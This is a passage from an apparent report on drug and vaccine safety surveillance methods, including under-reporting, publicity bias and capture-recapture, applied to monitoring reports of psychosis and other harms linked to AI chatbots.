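Infants also get intussusception without any vaccine, so CDC calculated how many cases would fall in the week after a dose by coincidence.

The manufacturer estimated that infants had received 1.5 million doses by 1 June. If each dose opens a window of one week, the total time in those windows is

1,500,000 × 7/365 ≈ 28,800 infant-years

Hospitals in New York had admitted 51 infants with intussusception per 100,000 infant-years between 1991 and 1997, before the vaccine existed. The expected number of coincidental cases is therefore

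28,800 × 51/100,000 ≈ 14.7

CDC gave it as 14 to 16. Among infants vaccinated before 1 June, VAERS had 11 cases that began within a week of a dose:

observed/expected = 11/14.7 ≈ 0.75

This would mean that vaccinated infants had fewer obstructions than usual only if VAERS had received more than 75% of the cases. The New York rate comes from hospital discharge records, which should include nearly every case, but the 11 are only the cases that somebody reported. At exactly 75% the ratio would be 1, and any lower share implies an excess. If people had reported half the cases, the true number would be 22 and the ratio 1.5. If they had reported a tenth, the ratio would be 7.5. In such a comparison, a ratio well above 1 is strong evidence of harm, provided the diagnoses and the background rate are right, but a ratio below 1 gives very little reassurance.

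The background rate was also too crude, because incidence varies with age. *Risk of Intussusception After Rotavirus Vaccination* (2017) gives 19.2 cases per 100,000 in the first three months of life and 98.5 at six to eight months. If all the doses had gone to infants under three months, the expected number would be only about 5.5, and the 11 reported cases would already be double that. This assumption is extreme because later doses went to older infants, but the median age of the 15 patients was three months.

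The timing of the cases was harder to explain as coincidence or biased reporting. Twelve cases began in the first week after a dose, all between the third and seventh day, and only one began in the second week. Coincidental cases would be spread fairly evenly. Doctors are probably more likely to report an illness that comes soon after a vaccination, but that should also have produced reports of cases that began in the first two days, and there were none.

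CDC then turned to two places where investigators were searching hospital records for every case. In the week after a dose, the rate was 292 per 100,000 infant-years in Minnesota and 314 at Kaiser Permanente in Northern California, both about six times the New York rate. These rates work out to only three infants in Minnesota and one in Northern California, so their agreement is weak evidence. CDC said neither study was large enough to settle the question.

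On 16 July 1999 the CDC nevertheless recommended postponing the vaccine until November. The delay carried little risk because the rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country. *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*, a CDC account from 2004, describes the larger studies that soon confirmed the link. A case-control study in 19 states found that the risk of intussusception three to seven days after the first dose was 37 times that of unvaccinated infants (95% interval 12.6 to 110.1). A study of 463,277 children in managed care found a 30-fold risk (8.8 to 104.9). The vaccine caused one extra case for every 5,000 to 11,000 infants who received it, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October.

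At the CDC's rounded rate of one case per 10,000 doses, 1.5 million doses would have caused about 150 cases. VAERS had received reports of perhaps a tenth of them when the CDC acted.

### Six blood clots

On 13 April 2021, *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine* (Schuchat and Marks, 2021) recommended pausing use of the vaccine. Americans had received more than 6.8 million doses, and six women aged 18 to 48 had developed clots in the veins that drain the brain, along with low platelet counts. Their symptoms began 6 to 13 days after vaccination. The pause was partly meant to warn doctors, because heparin, the usual treatment for clots, can be dangerous in these patients.

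Six cases is fewer than one per million doses, but the combination of brain clots and low platelets is very odd. Platelets help blood clot, so people with too few normally bleed. According to *Immune Responses against SARS-CoV-2*, doctors had previously seen such brain clots mainly in patients with blood cancers or autoimmune disease, including an immune reaction to heparin. No such cases had appeared after the two mRNA vaccines, which far more Americans had received. European doctors had just described the same illness after the AstraZeneca vaccine, which uses a modified adenovirus, as Johnson & Johnson's does.

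*Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021) reported that by 21 April, reviewers had confirmed 15 cases in 7.98 million doses, including clots in other unusual places. The overall rate was 1.9 per million doses, but it was 7.0 per million in women aged 18 to 49, 0.9 in older women and zero in men. Three of the 15 patients had died. On 23 April the advisory committee voted 10 to 4 to resume vaccination with a warning. Its modelling predicted that over six months, resuming vaccination would cause 26 clotting cases and prevent 586 to 1,435 deaths from COVID-19. A later review of more than 17 million doses also confirmed the risk, and the vaccine is no longer available in the United States, according to CDC's *Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) Publications*.

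Finding these cases took clinical judgement as well as reports. *Safety Monitoring of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine* (Shay, Gee and colleagues, 2021) covers 13,725 VAERS reports for the vaccine up to 21 April, 97% of them non-serious. Reviewers had confirmed 17 clotting cases by 25 April, or about one for every 800 reports. VAERS staff ask doctors for medical records whenever a report describes a serious event, and the records can change the assessment considerably. Of 79 reports of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, reviewers had confirmed only four and were still examining another four.

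CDC was also running v-safe, an active system that sent vaccinated people regular health surveys by text message. It included 338,765 Johnson & Johnson recipients, so at 1.9 cases per million, the expected number of cases among them was 0.6. Only a system open to the whole country had a good chance of detecting such a rare event within weeks, even though it missed many cases.

### How much goes unreported

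*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), a systematic review by Hazell and Shakir, covers 37 studies from 12 countries. Researchers in each study looked intensively for drug reactions, for example in a hospital or a general practice, and then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. The median share of reactions that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates lay between 82% and 98%. The correction for under-reporting varies widely across that range, from five or six reactions per report at 82% to fifty at 98%.

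Most serious reactions go unreported too. In five studies of general practice, the median share that went unreported was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, the median for serious reactions was 95%. In 19 studies that each looked at a particular serious reaction to a particular drug, it was 85%.

In *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* (2020), Miller, McNeil and colleagues compared VAERS with the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a CDC network of healthcare organisations whose electronic records link vaccinations to later diagnoses. They divided the rate of an event in VAERS by its rate in the Datalink, which they treated as the true rate. By this measure, VAERS received reports of 13% to 76% of anaphylaxis cases and 12% to 64% of cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves.

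| Vaccine | Anaphylaxis per million doses, Datalink | Datalink cases behind that rate | Anaphylaxis per million doses, VAERS | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shingles (live) | 6.58 | 2 | 1.6 | 24% |
| Chickenpox | 5.77 | 5 | 1.2 | 21% |
| Measles, mumps and rubella | 5.14 | 3 | 1.31 | 25% |
| Pneumococcal | 2.86 | 2 | 0.38 or 0.77 | 13% or 27% |
| Human papillomavirus (HPV) | 2.58 | 2 | 0.63 | 24% |
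| Pandemic flu, 2009 | 2.11 | 3 | 1.6 | 76% |
| Flu, all types | 1.53 | 17 | 0.2 | 13% |

The third column is each Datalink rate multiplied by the number of doses, and it makes most of the percentages look unreliable, though the 13% for flu vaccines is more dependable. The rate for the pandemic flu vaccine is based on only three cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 6.2 per million, and VAERS could have received anywhere from a quarter of the cases to all of them. The highest figure for Guillain-Barré syndrome, 64% after the HPV vaccine, depends on a single Datalink case in 2.8 million doses. The pneumococcal vaccine has two figures because two groups reviewed its VAERS reports over different years and by different rules, and only one checked the diagnoses.

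Still, it is fairly clear that VAERS receives a much larger share of serious events than of trivial ones. Miller and colleagues cite earlier estimates that it received reports of 68% of cases of paralysis caused by the oral polio vaccine, but less than 1% of rashes after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine.

### When missing reports distort a comparison

Underreporting doesn't bias a comparison if it is equal on both sides. If the rates in the table are taken at face value, doctors and patients reported 24% of anaphylaxis cases after both the shingles and the HPV vaccines. The shingles rate is 2.6 times the HPV rate in the Datalink and 2.5 times in VAERS, so the comparison is almost the same even though VAERS is missing three-quarters of the cases. It is only less precise, because there are fewer cases.

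Uneven reporting can hide a real difference in risk. The shingles and pandemic flu vaccines have the same anaphylaxis rate in VAERS, 1.6 per million, but in the Datalink, anaphylaxis was three times as common after the shingles vaccine. The difference didn't appear in VAERS because people reported 76% of cases after the pandemic flu vaccine but only 24% after the shingles vaccine. Uneven reporting can also exaggerate a difference. In VAERS, the pandemic vaccine's rate is eight times that of flu vaccines in general, but in the Datalink it is only 1.4 times as high.

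Comparing the ratio of seizure reports to fever reports after two vaccines can also work despite underreporting, provided that each kind of event is equally likely to be reported after either vaccine. Suppose that 100 seizures and 10,000 fevers follow each vaccine, and that parents report half of the seizures and 1% of the fevers. Each vaccine then has 50 seizure reports and 100 fever reports. This makes seizures look far too common relative to fevers, but the reporting odds ratio comparing the two vaccines is correctly 1. If a rumour links the first vaccine to seizures, parents might instead report 80% of seizures after that vaccine and 20% after the other. The first would then have 80 seizure reports and the second 20, with 100 fever reports each, giving an odds ratio of 4 although the risks are identical.

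### Why people do not report

Some differences in reporting have plain causes. During the 2009 flu pandemic, CDC promoted VAERS heavily and worked with the American Academy of Neurology to encourage reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome. Miller and colleagues estimate that VAERS received reports of 55% of cases after the pandemic vaccine among men aged 17 to 44 in the US military, which has its own reporting policy, and 15% among civilian men of the same age. These estimates rest on just five military reports and eight civilian ones. Miller and colleagues also suggest that neurologists and intensive-care doctors, who treat the syndrome but seldom give vaccines, may not know that a patient was recently vaccinated.

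*Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 65 studies, mostly surveys of pharmacists, doctors and nurses. It sorted the reasons for underreporting using a list based on the "seven deadly sins" that Inman proposed in 1976. Ignorance, which includes not recognising a reaction, not knowing how to report one, and believing that only serious or unexpected reactions need reporting, came up in 86% of the studies. Lethargy, which covers lack of time, forgetfulness and reluctance to take on extra work, came up in 85%. Some professionals assumed that any drug on the market must be safe (46% of studies), feared looking foolish for reporting a mere suspicion (45%), or thought it nearly impossible to tell whether a drug was responsible (34%).

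These percentages are shares of studies, so they do not mean that 86% of doctors are ignorant of the rules. On average, 38% of respondents in the relevant studies gave ignorance as a reason and 33% gave lethargy. Surveys also capture only the reasons that people know about and will admit to, so they miss cases where the doctor never connected the illness with the drug. García-Abeijon and colleagues found little change since their previous review in 2009, although short courses for staff raise reporting for a while.

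### Estimating the cases that nobody reported

Researchers can estimate how many cases are missing from two incomplete lists by checking how many cases appear on both. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. For example, they mark and release some fish, then later check what fraction of a second catch is marked.

Suppose that a reporting system has 60 cases of some illness, and that researchers searching hospital records in the same region find 50, of which 20 are also in the reporting system. The system therefore held 20 of the 50 hospital cases, or 40%. If it held 40% of all cases, its 60 reports imply a total of

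60/0.4 = 60 × 50/20 = 150 cases

The two lists contain 90 different people between them, so about 60 cases are on neither.

The estimate depends on matching people correctly. If wrong birth dates hid five of the 20 matches, the overlap would be 15 and the estimated total 200. The estimate also assumes that being on one list does not make a person more likely to be on the other, which is often false because severe cases are easier to find. Suppose there are 100 severe cases, and each list includes half of them, and 100 mild cases, and each list includes a tenth. Each list then has 60 cases, with about 26 in common, and the formula gives a total of 138 instead of 200. Adding a third list can help because analysts can then check whether some lists overlap more than they would by chance.

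*Enhancing vaccine safety surveillance* (2001) applied the method to RotaShield, using three lists: VAERS, the 19-state case-control study and the managed-care study. After matching infants on birth date, sex, state, vaccination date and diagnosis date, the researchers had 84 cases and 35 matches, and estimated that VAERS had received 47% of the cases. The 15 reports of July 1999 had suggested only about a tenth. Late reporting is the most likely explanation for the difference. By the end of the year, VAERS had 112 reports of infants who had fallen ill before mid-August, so nearly 100 arrived after CDC's first calculation. An estimate of completeness made after an alarm may therefore be far too high for the period before it.

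### Counting every case, every week

Like Sentinel, the Vaccine Safety Datalink includes cases that nobody suspected a vaccine of causing. One of its anaphylaxis studies covered about 9.3 million members and 25 million doses. The network's analysts can compare observed and expected cases week by week, a method called rapid cycle analysis.

Testing the data every week raises more false alarms than testing once. A single test with a 5% error rate raises a false alarm for one harmless vaccine in 20. If analysts repeat that test 50 times as the data accumulate, they will raise a false alarm for about one in three, because each test is another chance for a random fluctuation to exceed the test's threshold.

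The remedy is to fix the total chance of a false alarm in advance and divide it among the looks. With five looks and a total of 5%, each look could have a 1% chance of a false alarm, and the chance of any false alarm would be at most 5%. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* describes more flexible versions of this rule and credits the Datalink with pioneering such methods for monitoring vaccines and drugs.

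The Datalink's own method, the maximised sequential probability ratio test, uses one threshold for the whole surveillance period. If c is the number of cases so far and μ the number expected from the background rate, the statistic is

c × ln(c/μ) − (c − μ)

whenever c is greater than μ, and zero otherwise. It measures how much better an increased risk explains the count than the background rate does. Suppose that the analysts plan to continue until the background rate alone would have produced ten cases. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%, they need a threshold of about 3.5. At a point where they expect two cases, six observed cases give 2.6, and surveillance continues. Seven give 3.8, and the alarm goes off. An ordinary one-time test would have flagged six, so at this point the price of looking every week is one additional case.

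The expected count can still be wrong. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes how the Datalink team tested its system on older vaccines with known risks. The old whole-cell whooping cough vaccine seemed to cause fewer seizures than its gentler replacement, contrary to earlier studies. The recorded rate of seizures had been changing over time, most likely because the participating organisations had become better at collecting data.

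Researchers also need to follow up an alarm with a proper study, because quick weekly comparisons can adjust for only a few differences between people. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* reviewed 18 rapid cycle analyses and found that two-thirds reported no such follow-up.

The Datalink is also limited by its size, since its members are about 3% of Americans. If they had received 3% of the first 7.98 million Johnson & Johnson doses, one would expect about half a case of the clotting disorder among them. The network would have been much better at detecting the harm from rotavirus vaccine, which was about fifty times as common.

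### What made these harms easy to find

Doctors could recognise both conditions, and reviewers could confirm them from records. A bowel folded into itself shows up on a scan, and a neurologist will remember a young woman with brain clots and too few platelets. The people monitoring VAERS also knew what to look for, because the rotavirus trials had warned of the bowel condition and European reports had described the clots. Cutroneo and colleagues consider spontaneous reports the best source for events that are rare, serious and often caused by drugs. Rarity alone did not prevent reporting, since the oral polio vaccine paralysed about one person per million doses and VAERS received most of those cases.

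The known date of each vaccination and the onset of harm within days helped just as much. About 29 coincidental obstructions would be expected in the two weeks after 1.5 million doses of RotaShield, so another 150 would multiply the total by six. If the same 150 had been spread over the year after each dose, they would have added only 20% to a background of about 765. With a tenth of the cases reported and no cluster in the first week, VAERS would almost certainly have missed the increase. The CDC account of 2004 lists disorders with a delayed or gradual onset among the hardest to investigate. Psychosis often begins gradually, is far more common than either of these conditions, and may follow months of conversations with a chatbot rather than a single dose.

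## A thyroid pill and a flu vaccine: what news coverage does to reports

The press has written a great deal about "AI psychosis", and some people will report harm from a chatbot because they have read about somebody else's. This is called stimulated reporting, where publicity raises the number of reports without any rise in events. A thyroid tablet in New Zealand and a flu vaccine in Finland both attracted heavy news coverage. Most of the complaints about the tablet probably had little to do with what was in it, but the vaccine did cause narcolepsy.

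### A new tablet in New Zealand

People whose thyroid gland makes too little hormone take a replacement called levothyroxine, usually for life. About 70,000 New Zealanders had this condition, and Eltroxin was the only brand the government funded. In mid-2007 the manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, began supplying a new version. According to *Eltroxin Formulation Change*, a chronology by New Zealand's medicines regulator, Medsafe, the hormone still came from the same Austrian factory, but cellulose, talc and silica had replaced lactose and acacia among the inactive ingredients. The new tablets were also larger, and the 100-microgram ones were white instead of yellow.

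New Zealand's reporting centre had received 14 reports about thyroxine since 1973. The centre's director, M. Tatley, writes in *The Eltroxin formulation change* (Medsafe, 2008) that it then received 663 between October 2007 and the end of August 2008, 622 of them after newspapers and television took up patients' complaints in mid-June. By the end of the year Medsafe counted 1,384.

Before the news coverage, 41 reports arrived over about eight months. The old rate would have produced fewer than one in that time, so something had already changed. Perhaps patients had only noticed that their tablets looked different, but the new tablet may also have delivered slightly less hormone.

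Medsafe had approved the new tablet on the basis of a study in which 36 healthy volunteers each took one large dose of it and one of an earlier Eltroxin tablet, about five weeks apart. Regulators accept two versions as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of new to old lies between 80% and 125%, both for the total amount absorbed and for the peak level in the blood. With the hormone made by the volunteers' own bodies subtracted, the interval was 82% to 98% for the total and 77% to 89% for the peak, so the peak missed the limit. Medsafe reasonably accepted this because levothyroxine stays in the body for so long that the peak hardly matters. But the interval for the total lies entirely below 100%, so the volunteers probably absorbed a little less from the new tablet, perhaps 10% less. Medsafe expected a small number of patients to notice a difference after any such change.

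When the reports surged, the manufacturer and an independent laboratory each retested every batch supplied in New Zealand and found nothing wrong. Germany, the Netherlands and Singapore had seen no increase in reports, according to Medsafe's *Media Conference Information*.

A small loss of hormone could explain tiredness and weight gain in some patients, but not the eye pain and conjunctivitis that many others reported, or why more reports came from places with more newspaper coverage. Auckland, where the media paid the story little attention, has about 31% of the population but sent 16% of the reports. Bay of Plenty, Canterbury and Southland, where local papers covered it heavily, have about 22% of the population and sent 41%.

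Tatley nevertheless concluded that "a real issue is apparent". Patients described similar symptoms in their own words, without stock phrases from the news. Ninety-two improved after they stopped taking the new tablet or changed to another product, and four did not. In 30 cases the symptoms came back when the patient restarted the new tablet. Drug-safety assessors normally treat this pattern as good evidence about an individual case. But these patients knew which tablet they were taking, so their expectations could have produced both the recovery and the relapse. Giving patients the old and new tablets without telling them which was which would have been much more informative.

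### What television added

In *Impact of television coverage on the number and type of symptoms reported*, Faasse, Gamble and colleagues compared adverse event reports from the month before and the month after each of three television news stories about Eltroxin in 2008. The median number of adverse events reported per day rose from 0 to 13.5 after the first story, from 6 to 18.5 after the second, and from 12 to 15.5 after the third, though the third rise could be due to chance.

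The type of symptom reported changed too. Faasse and colleagues tracked seven symptoms that the stories had mentioned. Reports of these rose more steeply than total reports after the first story, and after the second they were the only ones to rise significantly. Journalists may have picked symptoms that patients were already reporting more often, which would produce some of this pattern without any influence from television. But the jump from zero is hard to explain without the television coverage.

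MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, studied a later New Zealand case and added comparison symptoms that the news had not mentioned. In 2017 the government's drug-buying agency moved 45,000 patients to a different generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. The reporting centre averaged 6 reports a month before any coverage, 25.5 during the newspaper coverage of early 2018, and 79 during four months of television coverage later that year. Patients on television spoke of suicidal thoughts, among other things.

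| Symptom | Mentioned on television | Reports per month before any coverage | Reports per month during television coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | Yes | 0.4 | 24.0 |
| Foggy brain | Yes | 0.2 | 8.3 |
| "Brain zaps" | Yes | 0 | 7.0 |
| Dizziness | No | 0.2 | 7.0 |
| Irritability | No | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Drug withdrawal | No | 0.4 | 4.3 |

Reports of every symptom rose, including those not mentioned on air, but only the increase in suicidal thoughts was clearly more than chance. Suicidal thoughts also rose from 6% to about 10% of all reported side effects. The 6% comes from two reports in five months, so the change in share is uncertain. If the change is real, a disproportionality analysis would have found a stronger link between the new tablet and suicidal thoughts after the broadcasts, even if the tablet did not cause them.

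### New reports or new symptoms

MacKrill and colleagues interpret the surge as a nocebo effect, in which the expectation of harm produces real symptoms. Their data can't show this, because the count of reports rises whether people feel worse or just report their symptoms more often. One woman may have had headaches for months, seen the news, and decided that her tablets were to blame. Another may have been well until the news made her anxious and attentive to twinges, and then developed headaches. Both would add a report to the count, but the news coverage harmed only the second woman.

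Dew, Gardner and colleagues (2018), in *Public engagement and the role of the media in post-marketing drug safety*, interpret the Eltroxin affair more favourably. They argue that since most drug reactions go unreported, the coverage prompted patients to send reports that the system would otherwise have missed. This could well be true of patients who had absorbed too little hormone. But only 45 of the 576 reports that Tatley analysed included an abnormal thyroid blood test, so it is unclear how many such patients there were.

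Blood tests from Israel give a better idea of how publicity affects patients. The same new tablet arrived there in February 2011, and news coverage peaked that October. *A Natural Experiment in Mass Media Modulated Pharmacokinetics After a Change in Tablet Formulation* (Kahan et al., 2013) used the records of a health plan with 18,106 patients on levothyroxine and looked most closely at 1,140 whose thyroid levels had been stable. If the new tablet had been much weaker, abnormal results should have become more common within weeks of its arrival. They rose only slightly before the publicity, and that rise could have been chance. The proportion of tests in the target range fell from 85% in February to 67.5% in December.

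Much of that fall came from patients who had stopped taking their tablets. Very high readings, which usually mean that a patient has stopped the drug, rose from 0.5% of tests to 3.8%. When Kahan and colleagues read a small sample of these patients' notes, almost all had stopped on their own initiative. The coverage had therefore made some people physically ill through their behaviour rather than their expectations. These are percentages of tests, and the publicity also affected who got tested. Of 1,078 patients who had gone a year without a test, 43% had one in October or November. By January the results were similar to those in September.

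Expectation could plausibly cause anxiety in chatbot users, or a worry about being addicted. It seems much less likely to cause psychosis severe enough to need hospital care, but that is a guess.

### Narcolepsy after a flu vaccine

In October 2009, Finland began vaccinating against pandemic flu with Pandemrix, a vaccine with an added ingredient that strengthens the immune response. A few months later, Finnish doctors began seeing unusual numbers of children with narcolepsy, a chronic disorder that causes overwhelming daytime sleepiness and often cataplexy, a sudden loss of muscle tone. According to *Narcolepsy and H1N1 influenza immunology a decade later*, a doctor named Partinen suspected a link to the vaccine in one child in December 2009, and Finnish neurologists discussed it in February 2010. The public heard about it on 16 August 2010, when the Swedish regulator issued a press release.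 From then on, parents of a sleepy teenager had a reason to ask a doctor about narcolepsy, especially if the teenager had been vaccinated.

Nohynek, Jokinen and colleagues (2012) designed their study, *AS03 Adjuvanted AH1N1 Vaccine Associated with an Abrupt Increase in the Incidence*, around this problem. They followed every child in Finland born between 1991 and 2005, about 916,000 children, of whom 75% had received the vaccine. They took vaccination dates from health-centre databases and diagnoses from hospital registers, so the study did not depend on anyone choosing to send in a report. Experts reviewed the medical records and confirmed 67 cases.

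The researchers ended their main follow-up on 15 August 2010, the day before the news. They dated each case from when a nurse or doctor first recorded a complaint of sleepiness, because parents might later misremember the symptoms as starting after the vaccination. By 15 August there were 46 cases among vaccinated children and seven among the unvaccinated. The rates were 9.0 and 0.7 per 100,000 person-years, a rate ratio of 12.7 (95% interval 6.1 to 30.8).

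Extending the follow-up to the end of 2010 gave a ratio of 11.4 (5.6 to 27.5). Excluding the cases that came to light after the publicity therefore made the estimate slightly higher. All 11 later cases were in vaccinated children, a pattern the news could have produced, but they amount to about 4.4 per 100,000 person-years, half the rate among vaccinated children before the publicity.

The news affected how doctors handled these children. Nohynek and colleagues describe referral dates for 60 of them. Doctors referred 27 to a specialist on or shortly after 16 August, and the average wait from referral to diagnosis fell from 122 days to 42. But doctors had already referred the other 33, including 18 before the end of February, when few family doctors had ever seen a child with narcolepsy.

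Nohynek and colleagues also tried earlier cut-off dates, going back to 22 February, and three other ways of dating the onset. The lower limit of the interval stayed well above 1 in every combination except one, which counted only children diagnosed by 22 February. Diagnosis took about four months, so there can have been very few such children.

If doctors had simply become better at recognising narcolepsy, they should have found more of it in unvaccinated children too. They found one case in that group between the start of vaccination and the publicity, compared with the 1.8 expected from the earlier rate. At the rate among vaccinated children, they would have found about 21.

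A Swedish study of the whole population found nearly a sevenfold risk in vaccinated children. In 2012 Nohynek and colleagues were puzzled that Britain had no signal, but an English study then found a 14-fold risk in people under 19, according to *Reassessment of the risk of narcolepsy in children in England*. The extra risk per person was lower in England, at about 1 case per 53,000 doses compared with 1 per 16,000 vaccinated children in Finland. *Interpretation of vaccine associated neurological adverse events* cites a meta-analysis that found a 5- to 14-fold increase in children and a 3- to 8-fold increase in adults. Studies of other pandemic flu vaccines in South Korea and the United States found no increase. Most of these later studies had to deal with diagnoses made after the publicity, so the Finnish estimate up to 15 August is better protected against bias from news coverage.

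### What 40 extra reports do to the ratio

Most surveillance begins with reports rather than a national cohort, and there publicity can do far more damage. In the invented example from the discussion of weight-loss drugs, drug X had 20 reports of suicidal ideation and 980 of other events, and its proportional reporting ratio (PRR) was about 10. Suppose that a television programme about X and suicide prompts 40 more people to report suicidal thoughts that they would otherwise have kept to themselves. Then a rises from 20 to 60:

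PRR = (60/1,040) / (2,000/999,000) = 0.0577/0.002002 ≈ 29

The reporting odds ratio rises from 10.2 to 30.5, and its 95% interval moves from 6.5–15.9 to 23–40, even though nobody has come to any new harm. An analyst who looked only at the interval would be more confident than before. Bayesian shrinkage doesn't help, because it protects against errors from small numbers of reports, and publicity has made the number large.

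Cutroneo and colleagues call this distortion notoriety bias. Its effect on the ratio depends on whether the publicity is about one event or the product in general. If the programme tripled every kind of report about X, there would be 60 reports of suicidal ideation and 2,940 of other events, and the PRR would still be 10. Publicity about one product can also increase reports about similar products. After the cholesterol drug cerivastatin was withdrawn for causing severe muscle breakdown, reports of muscle breakdown also rose for related drugs. A surge like this can mask the same harm in other drugs. Cutroneo and colleagues recommend recalculating the ratio over time to see whether it jumped just after a news story or a regulator's warning.

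### Telling publicity from a real rise

The two cases suggest several checks, though none is decisive alone.

| What to compare | If publicity explains the rise | If harm has increased |
|---|---|---|
| Onset dates and report dates | Many newly reported cases began long before the news | Onsets were already rising before the news |
| Cases recorded before the news | Little or no excess | The excess is already there |
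| Related symptoms that got no coverage | They rise less than the symptoms in the news | They rise at about the same rate |
| Places that got no coverage | Little or no rise | A similar rise |
| Who reports, and how severe the cases are | More patients and relatives, more mild cases | Little change in either |

Onset dates can't be compared with report dates for 324 of the 576 Eltroxin reports that Tatley analysed, because those reports gave no time of onset. Where the comparison is possible, it can reveal old symptoms that people have only now reported, but it can't rule out a nocebo effect, because nocebo symptoms begin after the news. A date recorded at the time is much better than a remembered one, which is why the Finnish researchers relied on notes by school nurses and doctors. Chat logs could serve the same purpose if they show when a user's delusions first appeared.

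Restricting the analysis to cases from before the news coverage is probably the most convincing check. It worked in Finland because the publicity began on a known day and there were already 53 cases. With Eltroxin it would leave 41 reports, which is still a large increase on the old rate but comes from well under 0.1% of patients. For chatbots there may be no clear cutoff date, since clinicians have become aware of the problem gradually.

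If a thyroid tablet is too weak, all the symptoms of thyroid deficiency should become more common, whether or not television mentions them, so a rise confined to the symptoms on the news suggests publicity. But a product can also cause one specific harm, as Pandemrix did, and then reports of the covered event would rise alone because the product is causing it. It helps to add a comparison event that the product could not plausibly cause, because any increase in reports of that event must come from a change in reporting.

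Changes in severity and in who reports are the weakest evidence of a publicity effect. Patients and relatives sent 43% of the Eltroxin reports, mostly after the coverage, and only 16 of the 576 were serious, which fits such an effect. But family doctors sent another 35%, and a real danger would also alarm patients and prompt them to report. Coverage of a grave harm can also attract reports of grave harm, as it did with venlafaxine and suicidal thoughts.

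Objective tests make this easier. Each of the 67 Finnish cases met a definition that required an abnormal result in a sleep laboratory or a low level of a particular brain chemical in the spinal fluid. A worried parent might bring a child to the clinic sooner, but the worry could not produce those results. Psychosis has no equivalent test, so a diagnosis depends more on what patients and families say.

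### How common these effects are

Publicity does not always produce a surge in reports. Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014), in *Stimulated Reporting*, compared the number of FAERS reports before and after an FDA alert for each of 100 drugs. A few drugs showed a clear jump, but most did not. For 43 drugs, they could also assign a sham alert, dated five quarters before the real one. Reports rose by at least half in the two quarters after seven of the real alerts and seven of the sham ones. Among 61 pairs of a drug and the specific event named in its alert, reports rose that much for 10 pairs after the real alert and 14 after the sham one.

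These results are reassuring, but the sham alerts are a poor control. The FDA often issues an alert because reports have been accumulating, and the sham dates fall in the period when that would have been happening. In the year-long comparison, the specific reports rose by at least half after 33 of the 61 sham alerts but only 17 of the real ones. A real warning is unlikely to suppress reports, so the rises after the sham alerts were probably the increases that led to the real ones. Hoffman and colleagues also had no data on how much news coverage each alert received, and they excluded drugs with fewer than 40 reports in the quarter before the alert, where publicity could have made the largest relative difference. A company that sold analyses of FAERS funded the work.

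Hoffman and colleagues list several narrower studies that did find an effect. In Italy, three of four regulatory warnings led to more reports. In Australia, the reporting odds ratios linking a sleeping pill to amnesia and to strange behaviour during sleep rose after media publicity. It seems that routine alerts to doctors usually have little effect on reporting, while news stories featuring patients can have a large one. Coverage of chatbots and psychosis is much more like those news stories.

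Reports can also rise and fall with the age of a product. In the 1980s, Weber described how reports about anti-inflammatory drugs in Britain climbed until about the end of the second year on the market and then declined. This Weber effect can make a new product look more dangerous than an old one simply because it is new, but it is not universal. Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues (2014), in *The Weber Effect*, looked for it in 62 drugs approved between 2006 and 2010, and the group later wrote that it may matter less than it once did. *Diverging Safety Signals*, a study of European reports on three treatments for spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, found the pattern for only one of them, and reports about another were still rising when the study ended.

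Analysts therefore can't apply a standard correction for a product's age, and have to plot each product's reports against its number of users. Without that number, a decline in reports after two years could mean that doctors had lost interest in reporting or that patients had switched to a newer product.

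## Public collections of chatbot harm reports

The nearest equivalents of VAERS for chatbots are a support group's web form, two databases of news stories about AI, and the complaints Americans send to a consumer-protection agency. They are passive surveillance only in a loose sense, because none of them was designed to monitor health.

### A support group's web form

The Human Line Project, a support group based in Montreal, runs an online form for people who believe that a chatbot harmed them or somebody close to them. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues analysed the responses at King's College London for *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (2026). The project received 137 responses from users and 100 from other people, mostly close relatives and partners, between 7 August 2025 and 2 February 2026. The researchers discarded 52 empty, overly vague or duplicate responses,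 leaving 95 first-hand and 90 second-hand accounts.

Pairs of raters with clinical experience read each account. They found delusions in 102 of the 185 (55%), and in 47 of those the person believed the AI was conscious. Thirty-nine people had been hospitalized, 16 of them involuntarily, and 31 had lost a job. Four of the second-hand accounts described a death by suicide.

ChatGPT featured in 126 accounts, or 68.1%. OpenAI had about 60% to 75% of web traffic to the main AI platforms in this period, according to figures collected by Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. ChatGPT's share of the reports is therefore about what one would expect if it were no more dangerous than its competitors.

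Nobody checked the accounts against medical records, and the raters often disagreed about what an account described. They gave the same rating for delusions in 70.8% of accounts before a third rater settled the rest. Some of that agreement is luck, which a statistic called Cohen's kappa removes. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance. Here the published figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 39% agreement:

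kappa = (0.708 − 0.392)/(1 − 0.392) = 0.52

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, so 0.52 is moderate. The raters agreed more on concrete facts, such as admission to hospital (0.74) and loss of sleep (0.80), and less on whether the episode was the first sign of a new mental illness (0.35). The count of 83 accounts that Morrin and colleagues put in that last category is therefore unreliable. A layperson's short account is much better evidence that somebody went to hospital than of what was wrong with them.

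### What relatives notice and users do not

The first-hand and second-hand accounts differ so much that averages across them can mislead.

| Recorded in the account | Users (95) | Relatives and others (90) | Did the relatives' form ask about it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 31% | 84% | Yes |
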